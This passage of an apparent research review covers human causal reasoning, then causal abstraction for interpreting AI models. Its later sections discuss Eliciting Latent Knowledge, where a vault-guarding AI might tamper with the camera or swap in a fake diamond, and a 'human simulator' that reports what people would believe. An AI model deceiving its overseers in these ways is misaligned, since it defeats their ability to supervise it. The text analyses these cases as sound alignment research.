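The error should disappear when the sphere starts above the grass on the side nearer the cannonball, where a hit may knock it into the hole. Suppose a hit has probability 0.8, and the sphere stays on the grass with probability 0.95 without a hit and 0.4 after one. Then the probability that the sphere is hit and stays on the grass is 0.32, and the probability that it stays on the grass at all is 0.51. Leaving out the cannonball raises the second probability to 0.95, so the combination would still be judged less likely, by a wider margin. In every scene in Ludwin-Peery and colleagues' first experiment, the sphere was at least partly over the hole, where the model predicts the error most strongly.

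Bass and colleagues tested the model on 60 new participants with 15 scenes, which combined five starting positions with three cannonball paths. Every participant judged all five probabilities in the equations for each scene. With only s left to fit, the model accounted well for the size of the error and how it changed from scene to scene. The model predicted where the error would shrink, which makes it better than a repair made after the fact.

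This result is weaker evidence for simulation than it seems, because Bass and colleagues put people's own ratings of P(H), P(G | H) and P(G | no H) into the equations. The experiment shows how people combine these judgments, but not that the judgments came from a simulation. Someone who used rules of thumb and forgot about the cannonball would make the same error.

Partial simulation also doesn't explain why people are bad at drawing the pendulum's path but good at catching its weight, since both tasks involve the same objects. Nor does it explain conjunction errors in games of pure chance and in judgments of character, where there are no moving objects to leave out. Those errors may have other causes. Ludwin-Peery's *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors* (2020) compared errors across many types of problem and found that the sizes of the errors were related only within some clusters.

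Leaving objects out is harder in a collapsing tower, because a push at one end can change the forces at the other, so a physics engine has to move all ten blocks together. In an older study of pulleys that Davis and Marcus discuss, the psychologist Mary Hegarty found that people trace the motion from one part to the next instead of picturing the whole system moving at once. That works for pulleys, but it isn't clear how people who work through three pulleys piece by piece could imagine ten blocks moving together.

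Bass and colleagues' model also doesn't explain how people carry out its first step, deciding which objects matter. It treats s as a number to fit. In the clips, the wording of the question gave people a cue. In a workshop full of tools, a person has to choose a handful of objects before any simulation starts, so the simulation can't make that choice.

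## Do people build a small causal model for each question?

People have to choose what to think about outside physics too. Someone predicting the winner of a boat race could consider the weather, the rowers' sleep, the age of the oars and more, but nobody has time to consider everything. One proposal is that people have general, open-ended lasting knowledge but reason on each occasion with a small temporary model of what seems relevant. If so, each formalism may be right about a different part of the mind, with lasting knowledge resembling a program and the temporary model resembling a short SCM.

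### Theories that generate graphs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, worked out in detail how an intuitive theory could produce causal graphs, an idea they had proposed in 2002. On their account, a theory has three parts:

- An ontology, which lists the kinds of things in a domain, with their properties and relations.
- Plausible relations, which determine what can affect what. Children know, for example, that a lamp is more likely than a fan to produce a spot of light, and that a fan is more likely than a tuning fork to blow out a candle.
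- Functional forms, which determine how an effect depends on its causes, such as whether two causes add up or either one is enough.

Given a particular situation, the theory generates a set of candidate graphs, and Bayesian inference weighs them against the evidence.

Their opening example is Edmond Halley, who noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Newton's physics allowed for either three comets, each on a parabola, or one comet that had returned twice on an elliptical orbit. Three separate comets were unlikely to follow the same path at such regular intervals by chance, so Halley concluded that there was only one and correctly predicted its return in 1758. The two explanations contain different numbers of comets, so they need graphs with different variables, but Newton's theory could generate both.

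In experiments by Gopnik and colleagues, children placed blocks on a detector that certain blocks, called blickets, activate. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose a child's theory is that one block in five is a blicket, that blocks can affect the detector but not each other, and that the detector lights up exactly when at least one blicket is on it. For two blocks, A and B, this theory generates four causal graphs. The child puts both blocks on the detector, and it lights up. The child then tries A alone, and it lights up again.

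| Arrows to the detector | Before any trial | After A and B together | After A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| From A only | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| From B only | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0 |
| From both | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

After two trials, the child is certain that A is a blicket. The probability for B rose to 0.56 after the first trial, then fell back to 0.20 after the second, because A alone can account for both trials. Two trials are enough only because the theory had already ruled out 21 of the 25 loop-free graphs that three variables can form.

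The functional form matters too. If the child thinks the detector also lights up 10% of the time with no blicket on it, the same two trials leave A at 0.90 and B at 0.25. Griffiths and Tenenbaum use these differences to explain why people need far more evidence in some domains than in others. People typically need tens of observations when they know little about how a cause might work, a handful for a simple machine, and only one collision to see that one object launched another.

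One of the studies they review, by the psychologist Michael Waldmann, fits this account well. Some participants believed that several variables produced one effect, and others believed that one variable produced several effects. Only the first group gave a variable less credit when another already explained the effect, as the child does with A and B. So participants' beliefs about the graph affected what they learned from the data. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum intend their framework to explain which conclusions a theory and some evidence support, not the mental steps people take to reach them. A person could reach the same conclusions without having a list of graphs in mind.

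### Mistakes with three variables

If people reason with small graphs, they should be fairly good at it, and in some ways they are. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, notes that people's inferences depend on the direction of the arrows, and that they know intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. But they also make two persistent mistakes.

One mistake people make is to violate the Markov condition, under which only a variable's effects can provide further information about it once its direct causes are known. In a chain X → Y → Z, someone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X, or about X from Z. For example, if exercise affects weight only through calorie balance, someone who knows the balance doesn't need to ask about exercise to estimate weight, but people still ask and change their estimate based on the answer.

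The other mistake concerns explaining away, which is what happened to block B. Studies usually find that people lower their estimate of one cause when they learn of another, but by less than they should (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020, *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*).

In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) asked whether vague instructions caused these mistakes. A sentence such as "X causes Y, which causes Z" doesn't rule out a direct link from X to Z or specify how strong any link is. They therefore showed 51 students the graph and then 32 cases, each a person with high or low levels of three substances in the body. Afterward the students estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one substance, and earned eight cents for each correct answer.

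In the chain, 12 of the 32 cases had Y and Z both high, and X was high in 9 of them. Another 4 had Y high and Z low, and X was high in 3 of those. So when Y was high, X was high 75% of the time whether Z was high or low. In the graph with two causes, X → Y ← Z, Y was high only when at least one cause was high, so if Y is high and Z is low, X must be high.

| Graph | What the students knew | Correct probability that X is high | Average answer |
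|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y high, Z high | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| X → Y → Z | Y high, Z low | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| X → Y ← Z | Y high, Z high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| X → Y ← Z | Y high, Z unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| X → Y ← Z | Y high, Z low | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| X → Y ← Z | Y unknown, Z high | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| X → Y ← Z | Y unknown, Z low | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The students showed no explaining away. Their estimate for X should have fallen from 1.00 to 0.60 when the other cause was present, but it stayed at about 0.7. The Markov mistake was also widespread. 44 of the 51 students leaned in the same direction, and for 19 of them the effect was statistically significant on just twelve answers.

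Other studies have found smaller mistakes. Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, list Markov violations from about zero to 0.21. In three experiments that did find explaining away, it was between a quarter and a little over half of the correct size. In their own experiment, 230 participants learned about the features of imaginary microbes from 55 to 58 examples without seeing a graph. In one data set with two causes, participants' estimates should have dropped by 0.35 when the second cause was present, but they dropped by 0.09. Since nobody had told participants which features were causes, the result is better evidence about how people learn correlations than about how they use a graph.

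### Why people make these mistakes

A defender of small graphs can say that participants used a reasonable graph that differed from the experimenter's. Someone who suspects a hidden link from X to Z is right to take X into account. This defense is reasonable for the chain, because 32 cases are too few to exclude a weak extra link. It is weaker for the graph with two causes. A hidden link between the causes would make them correlated even when Y is unknown, but the same students treated them as independent in that case, with answers of 0.52 and 0.51.

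Derringer and Rottman favor an explanation they call cue consistency: the more of the known variables are high, the more people expect the unknown one to be high. This accounts for both mistakes, but it is more a description of them than a mechanism.

The psychologists Davis and Rehder proposed a mechanism called the mutation sampler. Three variables that can each be high or low have eight possible combinations of values. The mutation sampler starts from a combination that looks typical, such as all high or all low, and moves at random from one combination to another, spending more time on the probable ones. After thousands of moves, the starting point would no longer matter and the answers would be correct. But people may make only a dozen or so moves, so the starting combinations turn up too often.

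Suppose a student's sample contains the all-high combination 1.5 times as often as it should. In the graph with two causes, that combination would count as nine cases instead of six, against four cases in which Y and Z are high and X is low. The estimate for X when both others are high then rises from 0.60 to 9/13, or 0.69. In the chain, the same distortion raises the estimate from 0.75 to 0.82 when Z is high and leaves it at 0.75 when Z is low, so Z seems to matter. This overcounting doesn't explain why students answered 0.69 when X was certain to be high. A third well-known error is giving answers too close to the middle, which *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* calls conservative inference. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* (2023) proposes that people combine their few samples with prior expectations, which could pull answers toward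 the middle.

Rehder used the mutation sampler to predict where Markov violations should disappear. In the experiment, one variable caused two others, which both caused a fourth. In the economic version, interest rates affected trade deficits and retirement savings, and both of these affected job mobility. When every cause made its effect more likely, the typical states were all variables present and all absent, and participants showed the usual violations. For other participants, in one of the four relations the cause prevented its effect. No combination of values fits all four of these relations, so the sampler has no typical state to start from. The violations did disappear, which is stronger evidence for the sampler than if it had only accommodated a result already known.

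If the mutation sampler is right, people have the small graph but calculate with it carelessly. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested language models on problems with two causes and one effect, and found that most explained away more strongly than people do and largely respected the Markov condition. A person and an AI could therefore have the same three-variable graph and still give different answers. An abstraction map can ignore this difference if it only has to find the person's concepts, but if it also has to predict the person's judgments, its target must include a model of the careless calculation.

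### From a story to a program

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which three or four variables mattered. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tried to model how people make that decision themselves. They call any system that builds a small model for each new problem and then reasons within it a Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA). It relies on two approximations:

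```
P(answer | question, everything the person knows)
  ≈ P(answer | question, the relevant part of what they know)
  ≈ P(answer | small temporary model)
```

The first approximation fails if the person overlooks something important, and the second fails if the model misrepresents what they did think of.

Their version uses a language model to find what is relevant and the probabilistic programming language WebPPL to reason about it. It turns a short story about a sports tournament into answers in four stages:

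1. The language model translates each result and question into a line of code. "Fey and Ollie lost to Lane and Jamie" becomes a condition that uses a function called `lost`, which nobody has defined yet.
2. The language model writes eight descriptions, in ordinary English, of what might matter and how, each with a list of which variables depend on which. It then scores them and keeps the best.
3. The language model writes a WebPPL program that follows this description and defines all the missing functions. The system keeps the program if it runs.
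4. WebPPL answers the questions by rejection sampling, with the results in the story as the evidence.

Suppose a story mentions that Kay won the first tug-of-war match but pulled a shoulder muscle and was weaker from then on. The original tug-of-war program has only strength and laziness, so it can't use this information. One program that the system wrote for the story contains new definitions, which look roughly like this:

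```
pulled_muscle(athlete, match) = flip(0.05)

pull(athlete, match) = strength(athlete) × effort(athlete, match)
                       × 0.7 if the athlete pulled a muscle earlier
```

If Kay's strength is 12, an opponent's is 10 and both make the same effort, Kay is the favorite when uninjured. The injury lowers Kay's effective strength to 8.4, so Kay should lose.

### Three experiments with sports stories

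Wong and colleagues compared the system with people on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon of skiing and shooting. In one tug-of-war story, Peyton, Avery, Blake and Casey play three matches in pairs, changing partners each time, and Peyton loses every match. Each story came with eight questions: three about athletes' strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match. Participants gave five answers to each question, so they could show how unsure they were or give answers for two different possibilities.

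Each experiment gave participants less help than the one before. In the first, 78 people read stories that explained how strength and effort combine to produce a result. In the second, 80 people read the same stories with the explanation cut to little more than the names of the variables. For the third, 20 people acted as sports commentators and added details that would change their own predictions, such as an energy drink, a bad night's sleep or Kay's shoulder. Another 20 people then judged nine stories that included these details.

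The system used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024. Wong and colleagues also had Llama answer the questions on its own, both directly and after reasoning in writing. For the first two experiments, they also wrote programs by hand for each sport as a further comparison.

They measured the match with people in two ways. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model's average answers and people's average answers follow a straight-line relationship. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions by measuring how far, on average, the answers in one would have to move to match the other. Suppose half the participants answer 20 and the other half 80, while a model always answers 50. The averages are identical, but the Wasserstein distance is 30.

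On both measures, the system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. The system matched people better overall than Llama alone did. Its advantage was largest in the third experiment, which included the commentators' details. The advantage was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, possibly because Llama's training data included published tug-of-war problems. For the biathlon, Llama alone did about as well as the full system.

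Llama on its own tended to give too much weight to surprising results. In one canoeing story, athlete A's teams usually beat athlete C's, but lost once. People judged C to be weak, but Llama rated C as strong because of the one upset and predicted that C's team would win the next race. A program with explicit variables for strength and effort can explain the upset as a lack of effort in that race.

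These results seem to conflict with the three-variable experiments, which suggested that people explain away too little. A WebPPL program explains away exactly as much as its definitions require, and here its answers matched people's. The match is partly due to the measure, since R² would be 1 even if people's answers always moved half as far from the middle as the program's. But that difference would increase the Wasserstein distance, and the system did well on that measure too. Sports may also be easier to reason about than unfamiliar substances in the blood. The programs' assumptions also differ from the usual textbook case. In one program, strong athletes are more likely to try hard, so learning that a winner tried hard is less of a reason to doubt the winner's strength.

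### Limits of the sports experiments

All three sports have the same structure, with one lasting trait and one that changes from match to match. Llama's prompts included complete example programs for the other two sports, so it could copy from a tug-of-war program when writing one for canoeing. Wong and colleagues found that Llama could rearrange the parts of these examples but struggled to invent new parts. It couldn't represent an injury that affects only later matches until they gave it a set of functions for before and after.

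The third experiment was less open than it sounds, because the researchers kept only nine of the 81 details the commentators wrote. They chose details about a single athlete and left out anything longer than a sentence or about the world in general, such as rain. The experiment demonstrates that the method can handle variables nobody planned for, but nine stories and 20 judges are too few to establish how often it would succeed.

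Llama is also a weak baseline by current standards. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better on their own and to write better programs inside the system. They don't know which improvement would be larger. A model that reasons better might match people less well if it avoids mistakes that people make.

Cutting down the explanations changed participants' judgments about canoe racing, presumably because they filled the gaps in their own ways. But the system gave nearly the same answers with and without the explanations (R² between 0.76 and 1.00, depending on the sport and question). Its answers were also smoother and less certain than people's, which tended to cluster at particular values.

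*Modeling Generalizable Physical Reasoning as Language-Guided Synthesis of Probabilistic Simulation Programs* describes PRISM, a related system that applies the idea to physics. For each question, language models write a program from ready-made functions for perceiving, editing and simulating a scene. On four kinds of physics problem, these programs explained people's judgments as well as earlier models written specially for each kind. This is evidence that the approach isn't limited to sports, although PRISM also relies on building blocks its designers chose. Tenenbaum (2026) defends the broader approach of combining language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of the mind in *Language Is Not All You Need*.

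None of this directly tests whether people's temporary models are small, or whether they change with the question. In the sports experiments, a single program answered all eight questions about a story. A person who reasoned with everything they knew about sports might have given the same answers. Better evidence comes from cases where leaving something out causes a mistake. The cannonball experiments are an example, if Bass and colleagues are right that people sometimes omit the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it.

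### Two targets for a translation

If people do work this way, a translation from an AI's model could target either the temporary model or the lasting knowledge that produces it. The temporary model would be much easier to target. For Peyton's three matches, a simple tug-of-war program needs four strengths, twelve efforts, six team totals and three results. An ordinary SCM with those 25 variables would give the same answers. The two predictions about new matches bring in a fifth athlete and add 15 variables, but somebody could still write out the whole list.

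But the list depends on the question. If somebody asks Kay's coach who will win the next match, the coach needs to think about the injured shoulder only as something that reduces Kay's pull. That model leaves out whether the shoulder hurts and whether another match would make it worse. If the question is whether Kay should compete at all, the coach will think of both immediately. An AI that looked for the coach's values in the first model would find no variable for Kay's health.

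A person's temporary models could all be joined into one large graph if they agreed where they overlap. The result would be much like the graph in Wentworth's account of the pointers problem, which the human only ever expands in pieces. In the cannonball experiment the models did not agree, since people rated a hit and a landing on the grass together as more likely than a landing on the grass with or without a hit. No single probability distribution can produce both answers, so no single SCM or program can contain both temporary models unchanged. Somebody would have to decide which answer represents what the person really believes. Most people would probably correct themselves here if they saw the two answers side by side, but a conflict between two models of what matters might be harder to settle.

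Mapping to people's lasting knowledge would avoid the need to choose among their temporary models, but it isn't clear what form that knowledge takes. For Griffiths and Tenenbaum, it is an abstract theory that somebody could write down, like the child's three assumptions about blickets. In Wong and colleagues' system, it is spread across the 70 billion parameters of a language model, and a program exists only after someone asks a question. If people's minds are like that, their lasting knowledge contains no finished program to map to, and the translator would also have to predict which model a person would build for each new question. The sports experiments can't distinguish between these two views, because a compact theory of sports that generated the same programs would have matched people's answers equally well.

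## What does it take to map an AI's model onto a fixed causal graph?

Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the AI's model would have to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere to predict that video correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, ask how to train an AI to report such facts.

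The main test case that Christiano and colleagues use has a fixed graph as the target. They assume that the AI and the human each reason with a Bayes net. The human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's net has no such node, but it has one for every position in space, which records what is there. A good translation would search all the positions for the diamond and set the human's node to match. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify precisely what such a translation should do in general, or even why one should exist. The theory of causal abstraction fills part of this gap by giving a test for whether a proposed translation is good, as long as both models are SCMs. It doesn't explain why a good translation should exist.

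### Translating before or after an intervention

We can state the test with a simple example in which a diamond is in a vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The owner can show it to visitors only if it is in the vault.

```
Low-level model (the AI's)
  V, B, A = 1 if a diamond is in the vault, in the bag, abroad
            (otherwise 0)
  S       = V                (the owner can show a diamond)

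Target model (the human's)
  L       = vault, bag or abroad
  S       = 1 if L = vault, otherwise 0
```

The abstraction map τ translates states, turning V = 0, B = 1, A = 0, S = 0 into L = bag, S = 0. A second map, ω, translates interventions. It turns do(V = 0, B = 1, A = 0), which puts the only diamond in the bag, into do(L = bag).

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the basic condition in 2017. As Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, restate it, the target model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if the following holds for every intervention i on a list of allowed ones:

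```
τ(result of i in the low-level model) = result of ω(i) in the target model
```

The equation expresses interventional consistency, the requirement that intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. If the models contain noise, each result is a probability distribution. In the example, putting the only diamond in the bag makes S = 0 in the AI's model, and the resulting state translates to L = bag, S = 0. Translating the intervention first gives do(L = bag), and the human's equation then also makes S = 0.

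The definition also requires every target state and every allowed target intervention to be the translation of something in the low-level model. Finally, if one low-level intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

Some bad translations still meet the condition. Suppose a lamp copies a switch when a fair coin lands heads and does the opposite when the coin lands tails. The lamp is on half the time however the switch is set, so a target model with no link between the switch and the lamp is an exact transformation. If the coin were biased, the target model would need the link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another case in which the condition holds although a causal link is lost, and notes that allowing fewer interventions weakens the condition.

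Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Their uniform transformations have to work for every distribution of the low-level noise, which rules out the lamp without a switch. In their τ-abstractions, τ also determines ω, so ω can no longer be chosen separately. A low-level intervention translates into a target intervention only if τ maps the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention onto exactly the target states compatible with the target intervention. For example, emptying the robber's bag leaves the diamond in the vault or abroad, but no setting of L allows only those two of its three values, so this intervention has no translation. In a strong τ-abstraction, every possible intervention on the target model has to be the translation of a low-level one.

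Most work on neural networks uses a stricter kind of map, which computes each target variable from its own separate group of low-level variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any such map amounts to dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the map would drop the voltages on the wires, merge the nodes for all the positions into one variable, and merge that variable's values until only the few in the human's model remained.

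### Eight states and three values

Each of the three places in the small vault can hold a diamond or not, which makes eight combinations. The variable L covers only the three with exactly one diamond. The graph needs more values or another variable to cover the other five, which have no diamond or more than one.

If there is no diamond anywhere, perhaps because someone has burned it, L needs a fourth value, "nowhere". That is an easy repair.

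A state with two diamonds is harder to translate. If one is in the vault and the other in the bag, L has no correct value. Translating this state as "vault" would give the right answer about what the owner can show visitors but the wrong one about whether the robber has a diamond to sell. The modeler could give L a value for each of the eight combinations of occupied and empty places, or replace it with three yes-or-no variables, but either change just copies the AI's model. With twenty places, L would need 21 values if there is at most one diamond and 1,048,576 if there is no such limit. The eight combinations also don't record which diamond belongs to the owner. Recording that would require a target that can refer to particular objects.

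If each place can be empty, hold a real diamond or hold a fake, there are 27 combinations, and 12 of them contain exactly one real diamond. L has a correct value in all 12, but it has the same value in states that differ only in their fakes. For example, when the real diamond is in the robber's bag, L = bag whether the pedestal in the vault is empty or holds a fake, but the camera shows a diamond only when the fake is there. A target model that predicts the camera's picture therefore needs at least one more variable.

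Geiger and colleagues allow an abstraction map to be undefined for some low-level states, so a modeler could define it for only the three ordinary states. The map would not be wrong about the other five, but it would be undefined when the AI does something unusual, such as manufacturing a second diamond, and people would probably want an answer in those cases.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one node is too simple, because "there isn't always a single diamond whose location is unknown". They add that Bayes nets can also describe more complex relationships. This is true for any fixed number of places and diamonds, but such a graph has the same problem with upper bounds as the radar screen with six slots.

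Christiano and colleagues also concede that people don't really think in Bayes nets. They defend the assumption by pointing to their method, a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for any possible case where it would fail. It is possible for an AI and a human to both use Bayes nets, so a strategy that fails in that case has failed, even if the case is unrealistic. They also expect a realistic AI to do something like inference in a Bayes net as part of its reasoning, and they found similar counterexamples in the other simple cases they considered.

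This is a convincing reason to use Bayes nets as a test, but a strategy that passed could still fail for a person whose model has no fixed list of variables. Christiano and colleagues plan to move on to messier cases once some strategy has passed the simple ones.

### A diamond over a trapdoor

A map can also fail when there is exactly one real diamond and everyone agrees that it is in the vault. Suppose the vault has a pedestal and a trapdoor that opens at midnight. The AI's model distinguishes a diamond on the pedestal from a diamond on the trapdoor, but both translate to L = vault. If somebody carries out do(L = vault) in the evening, the diamond will still be there in the morning if they put it on the pedestal, but not if they put it on the trapdoor. The same intervention on the target model therefore has two possible outcomes, and no equation that depends on L alone can produce both.

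The missing requirement is that a map may merge two low-level values only if they have the same downstream effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, and point out that researchers usually assume it and can rarely check it. A nutritionist who adds two kinds of cholesterol together violates the condition, because one kind raises the rate of heart disease and the other lowers it.

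The main example is about insurance. There are two cheap plans. Claims are approved 90% of the time under the first and 10% under the second. Company 1 offers the first plan with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1, while company 2 offers the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.4. Otherwise, each company offers an expensive plan. A data scientist merges the two cheap plans into one value, "cheap", and wants to know how often claims succeed under do(plan = cheap).

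Xia and Bareinboim treat the lost detail as random. In what they call a projected abstraction, do(plan = cheap) means choosing one of the cheap plans at random, in proportion to the probabilities they would have had anyway given their causes. At company 1, a cheap plan is the good one with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2 it is 0.26. The target model also needs a new arrow from the company to the approval. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan, but once the cheap plans are merged, the company also indicates which of them the customer is likely to have.

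They prove that an algorithm can build such a target model from any finite SCM without loops and any map that merges its variables and values in this way. If interventions are treated as random choices, the target model gives the same answers as the low-level model to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question. In an experiment with colored images of digits, the map reduced each image to "light" or "dark". A neural model with the new arrow became more accurate as it received more data, while one without it never learned the right answer.

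The same method partly works for the vault. Suppose a careful guard leaves the diamond on the trapdoor 10% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. After do(L = vault), the diamond is still there in the morning with probability 0.9 if the guard is careful and 0.4 if the guard is careless, so the target model gets an arrow from the guard to the outcome.

These averages are right as long as the diamond reaches its position in the usual way. An AI that chooses the exact position could break this assumption. If the trapdoor happens to suit one of the AI's other goals, the AI can put the diamond there every time, and a target model fitted to the careful guard will still give a 90% chance that the diamond is safe. The method is therefore better suited to predicting the effects of ordinary policies than to supervising an AI's plans. For supervision, somebody would have to add the trapdoor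 to the target model, along with every other detail that the AI's actions could make important.

### Swapping a network's internal states

Even when a good map exists, training may produce a different one. Christiano and colleagues compare two ways an AI could learn to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The direct translator computes the human's nodes from the AI's own nodes, as an abstraction map should. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the video correctly, so they do equally well on correctly labeled training examples. If a robber leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If the labels contain mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces them.

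In the toy vault, an intervention would tell them apart. If a researcher moves the diamond to the bag inside the AI's model but leaves the predicted video unchanged, only the direct translator's answer changes. To do this in a real neural network, the researcher must find which internal activity records the diamond's position.

Neural networks are convenient for such experiments, because researchers can read and set every internal value exactly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restated Beckers and Halpern's definitions for them. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues define for any model with inputs and outputs. It has four steps:

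1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that supposedly encode some variable of the target model.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the target model, by giving the variable the value it has for the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the outputs agree.

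Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. A plausible target model computes whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two results. If the base input is circle, circle, square, star, the answer is no because only the left pair matches. In the source input, the right pair is two squares. If the researcher has found the activations that encode whether the right pair matches, copying them from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer to yes.

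Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two inputs, each 0 or 1, determine two neurons through a rotation by 20 degrees. The inputs (1, 0) produce the activations (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) produces (0.34, 0.94). Copying only the first neuron's activation from the first case into the second gives (0.94, 0.94), which corresponds to impossible inputs of about 0.56 and 1.20. To swap a single input correctly, the researcher has to rotate the activations back, make the swap and then rotate them again. In practice nobody knows the right rotation, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it by adjusting the rotation until swaps have the effects they should have under the target model.

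Swaps can only test internal states that some available input produces, and Geiger and colleagues leave the map undefined for all others. A map that passed every test on ordinary nights in the vault could therefore still be wrong or undefined for the internal state that an unprecedented robbery would cause.

### Maps that fit any network

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without it. They prove that under five assumptions, some invertible map makes swaps in a network match swaps in any algorithm for the same task perfectly:

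1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
2. No layer of the network loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that every input produces its own pattern of activations. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from the pattern, calculate the algorithm's variables from it and assign the results to the places where the researcher will make the swap. The third assumption ensures that, after a swap, there are always activations the map can use to produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

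The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but real language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They tested language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The target algorithm had one inner variable, for the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, swaps matched the algorithm perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about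 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training.

The results were similar for a small network trained to compare two pairs. With a rotation, the match was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network does each step. With a flexible map, the difference between layers vanished, and even an untrained network reached more than 80%. One target, which copied the first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible maps were still too small for it.

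So in the vault case, a perfect score on swaps wouldn't show that the AI's model contains the human's concept of where the diamond is. If a layer keeps all the information in the video, a flexible map can compute what a person would conclude from the video, and the human simulator would then be part of the map.

A natural reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest language model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own skill, as a measure of what the model has learned should. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction to linear maps intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so they may also have learned part of the task on their own. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

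Another reply is that a real translation should work on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on other inputs. In the experiments, the learned maps worked on new sentences of the same kind but failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. This reply seems more useful for the vault, because researchers can hold back whole types of robbery and test the map on those. They need to know the right answers for the test, though, so they can't use robberies that fool everyone.

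Researchers could also weigh accuracy against the complexity of the map. They had a similar debate about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe can compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or penalize a probe's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate never reached a conclusion.

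### Measuring the error and learning the map

Despite these problems, a finite SCM has practical advantages as a target. A correct map is precisely defined, and researchers can test a proposed map by experiment and measure how far it falls short.

Geiger and colleagues build a measure of error from three choices: how to compare two target states, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the results. Suppose the low-level model adds whole numbers, the target model adds only multiples of ten, and the map rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. Adding 17 and 15 and then rounding gives 30, while rounding first gives 10 + 10 = 20, an error of 10. The same error occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5.

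Average error may be the wrong measure for supervising an AI. A map that is wrong about the vault on one night in a thousand has a tiny average error, but an AI that searches for plans with good-looking results may find that case. According to Geiger and colleagues, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error instead. The largest error is safer to use but harder to measure in a large network, because nobody can try every intervention.

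Felekis and colleagues learn a map from data that has to meet a standard between exact and uniform transformation. An exact transformation has to work for one distribution of the noise, and a uniform transformation has to work for all of them, which no finite data set can establish. Their algorithm minimizes the worst error over all noise distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. They report that the resulting maps performed better than those of earlier methods when the noise changed or part of the model was wrong. The algorithm assumes linear maps and noise that is added to each variable, and these assumptions are far from the conditions inside a large network.

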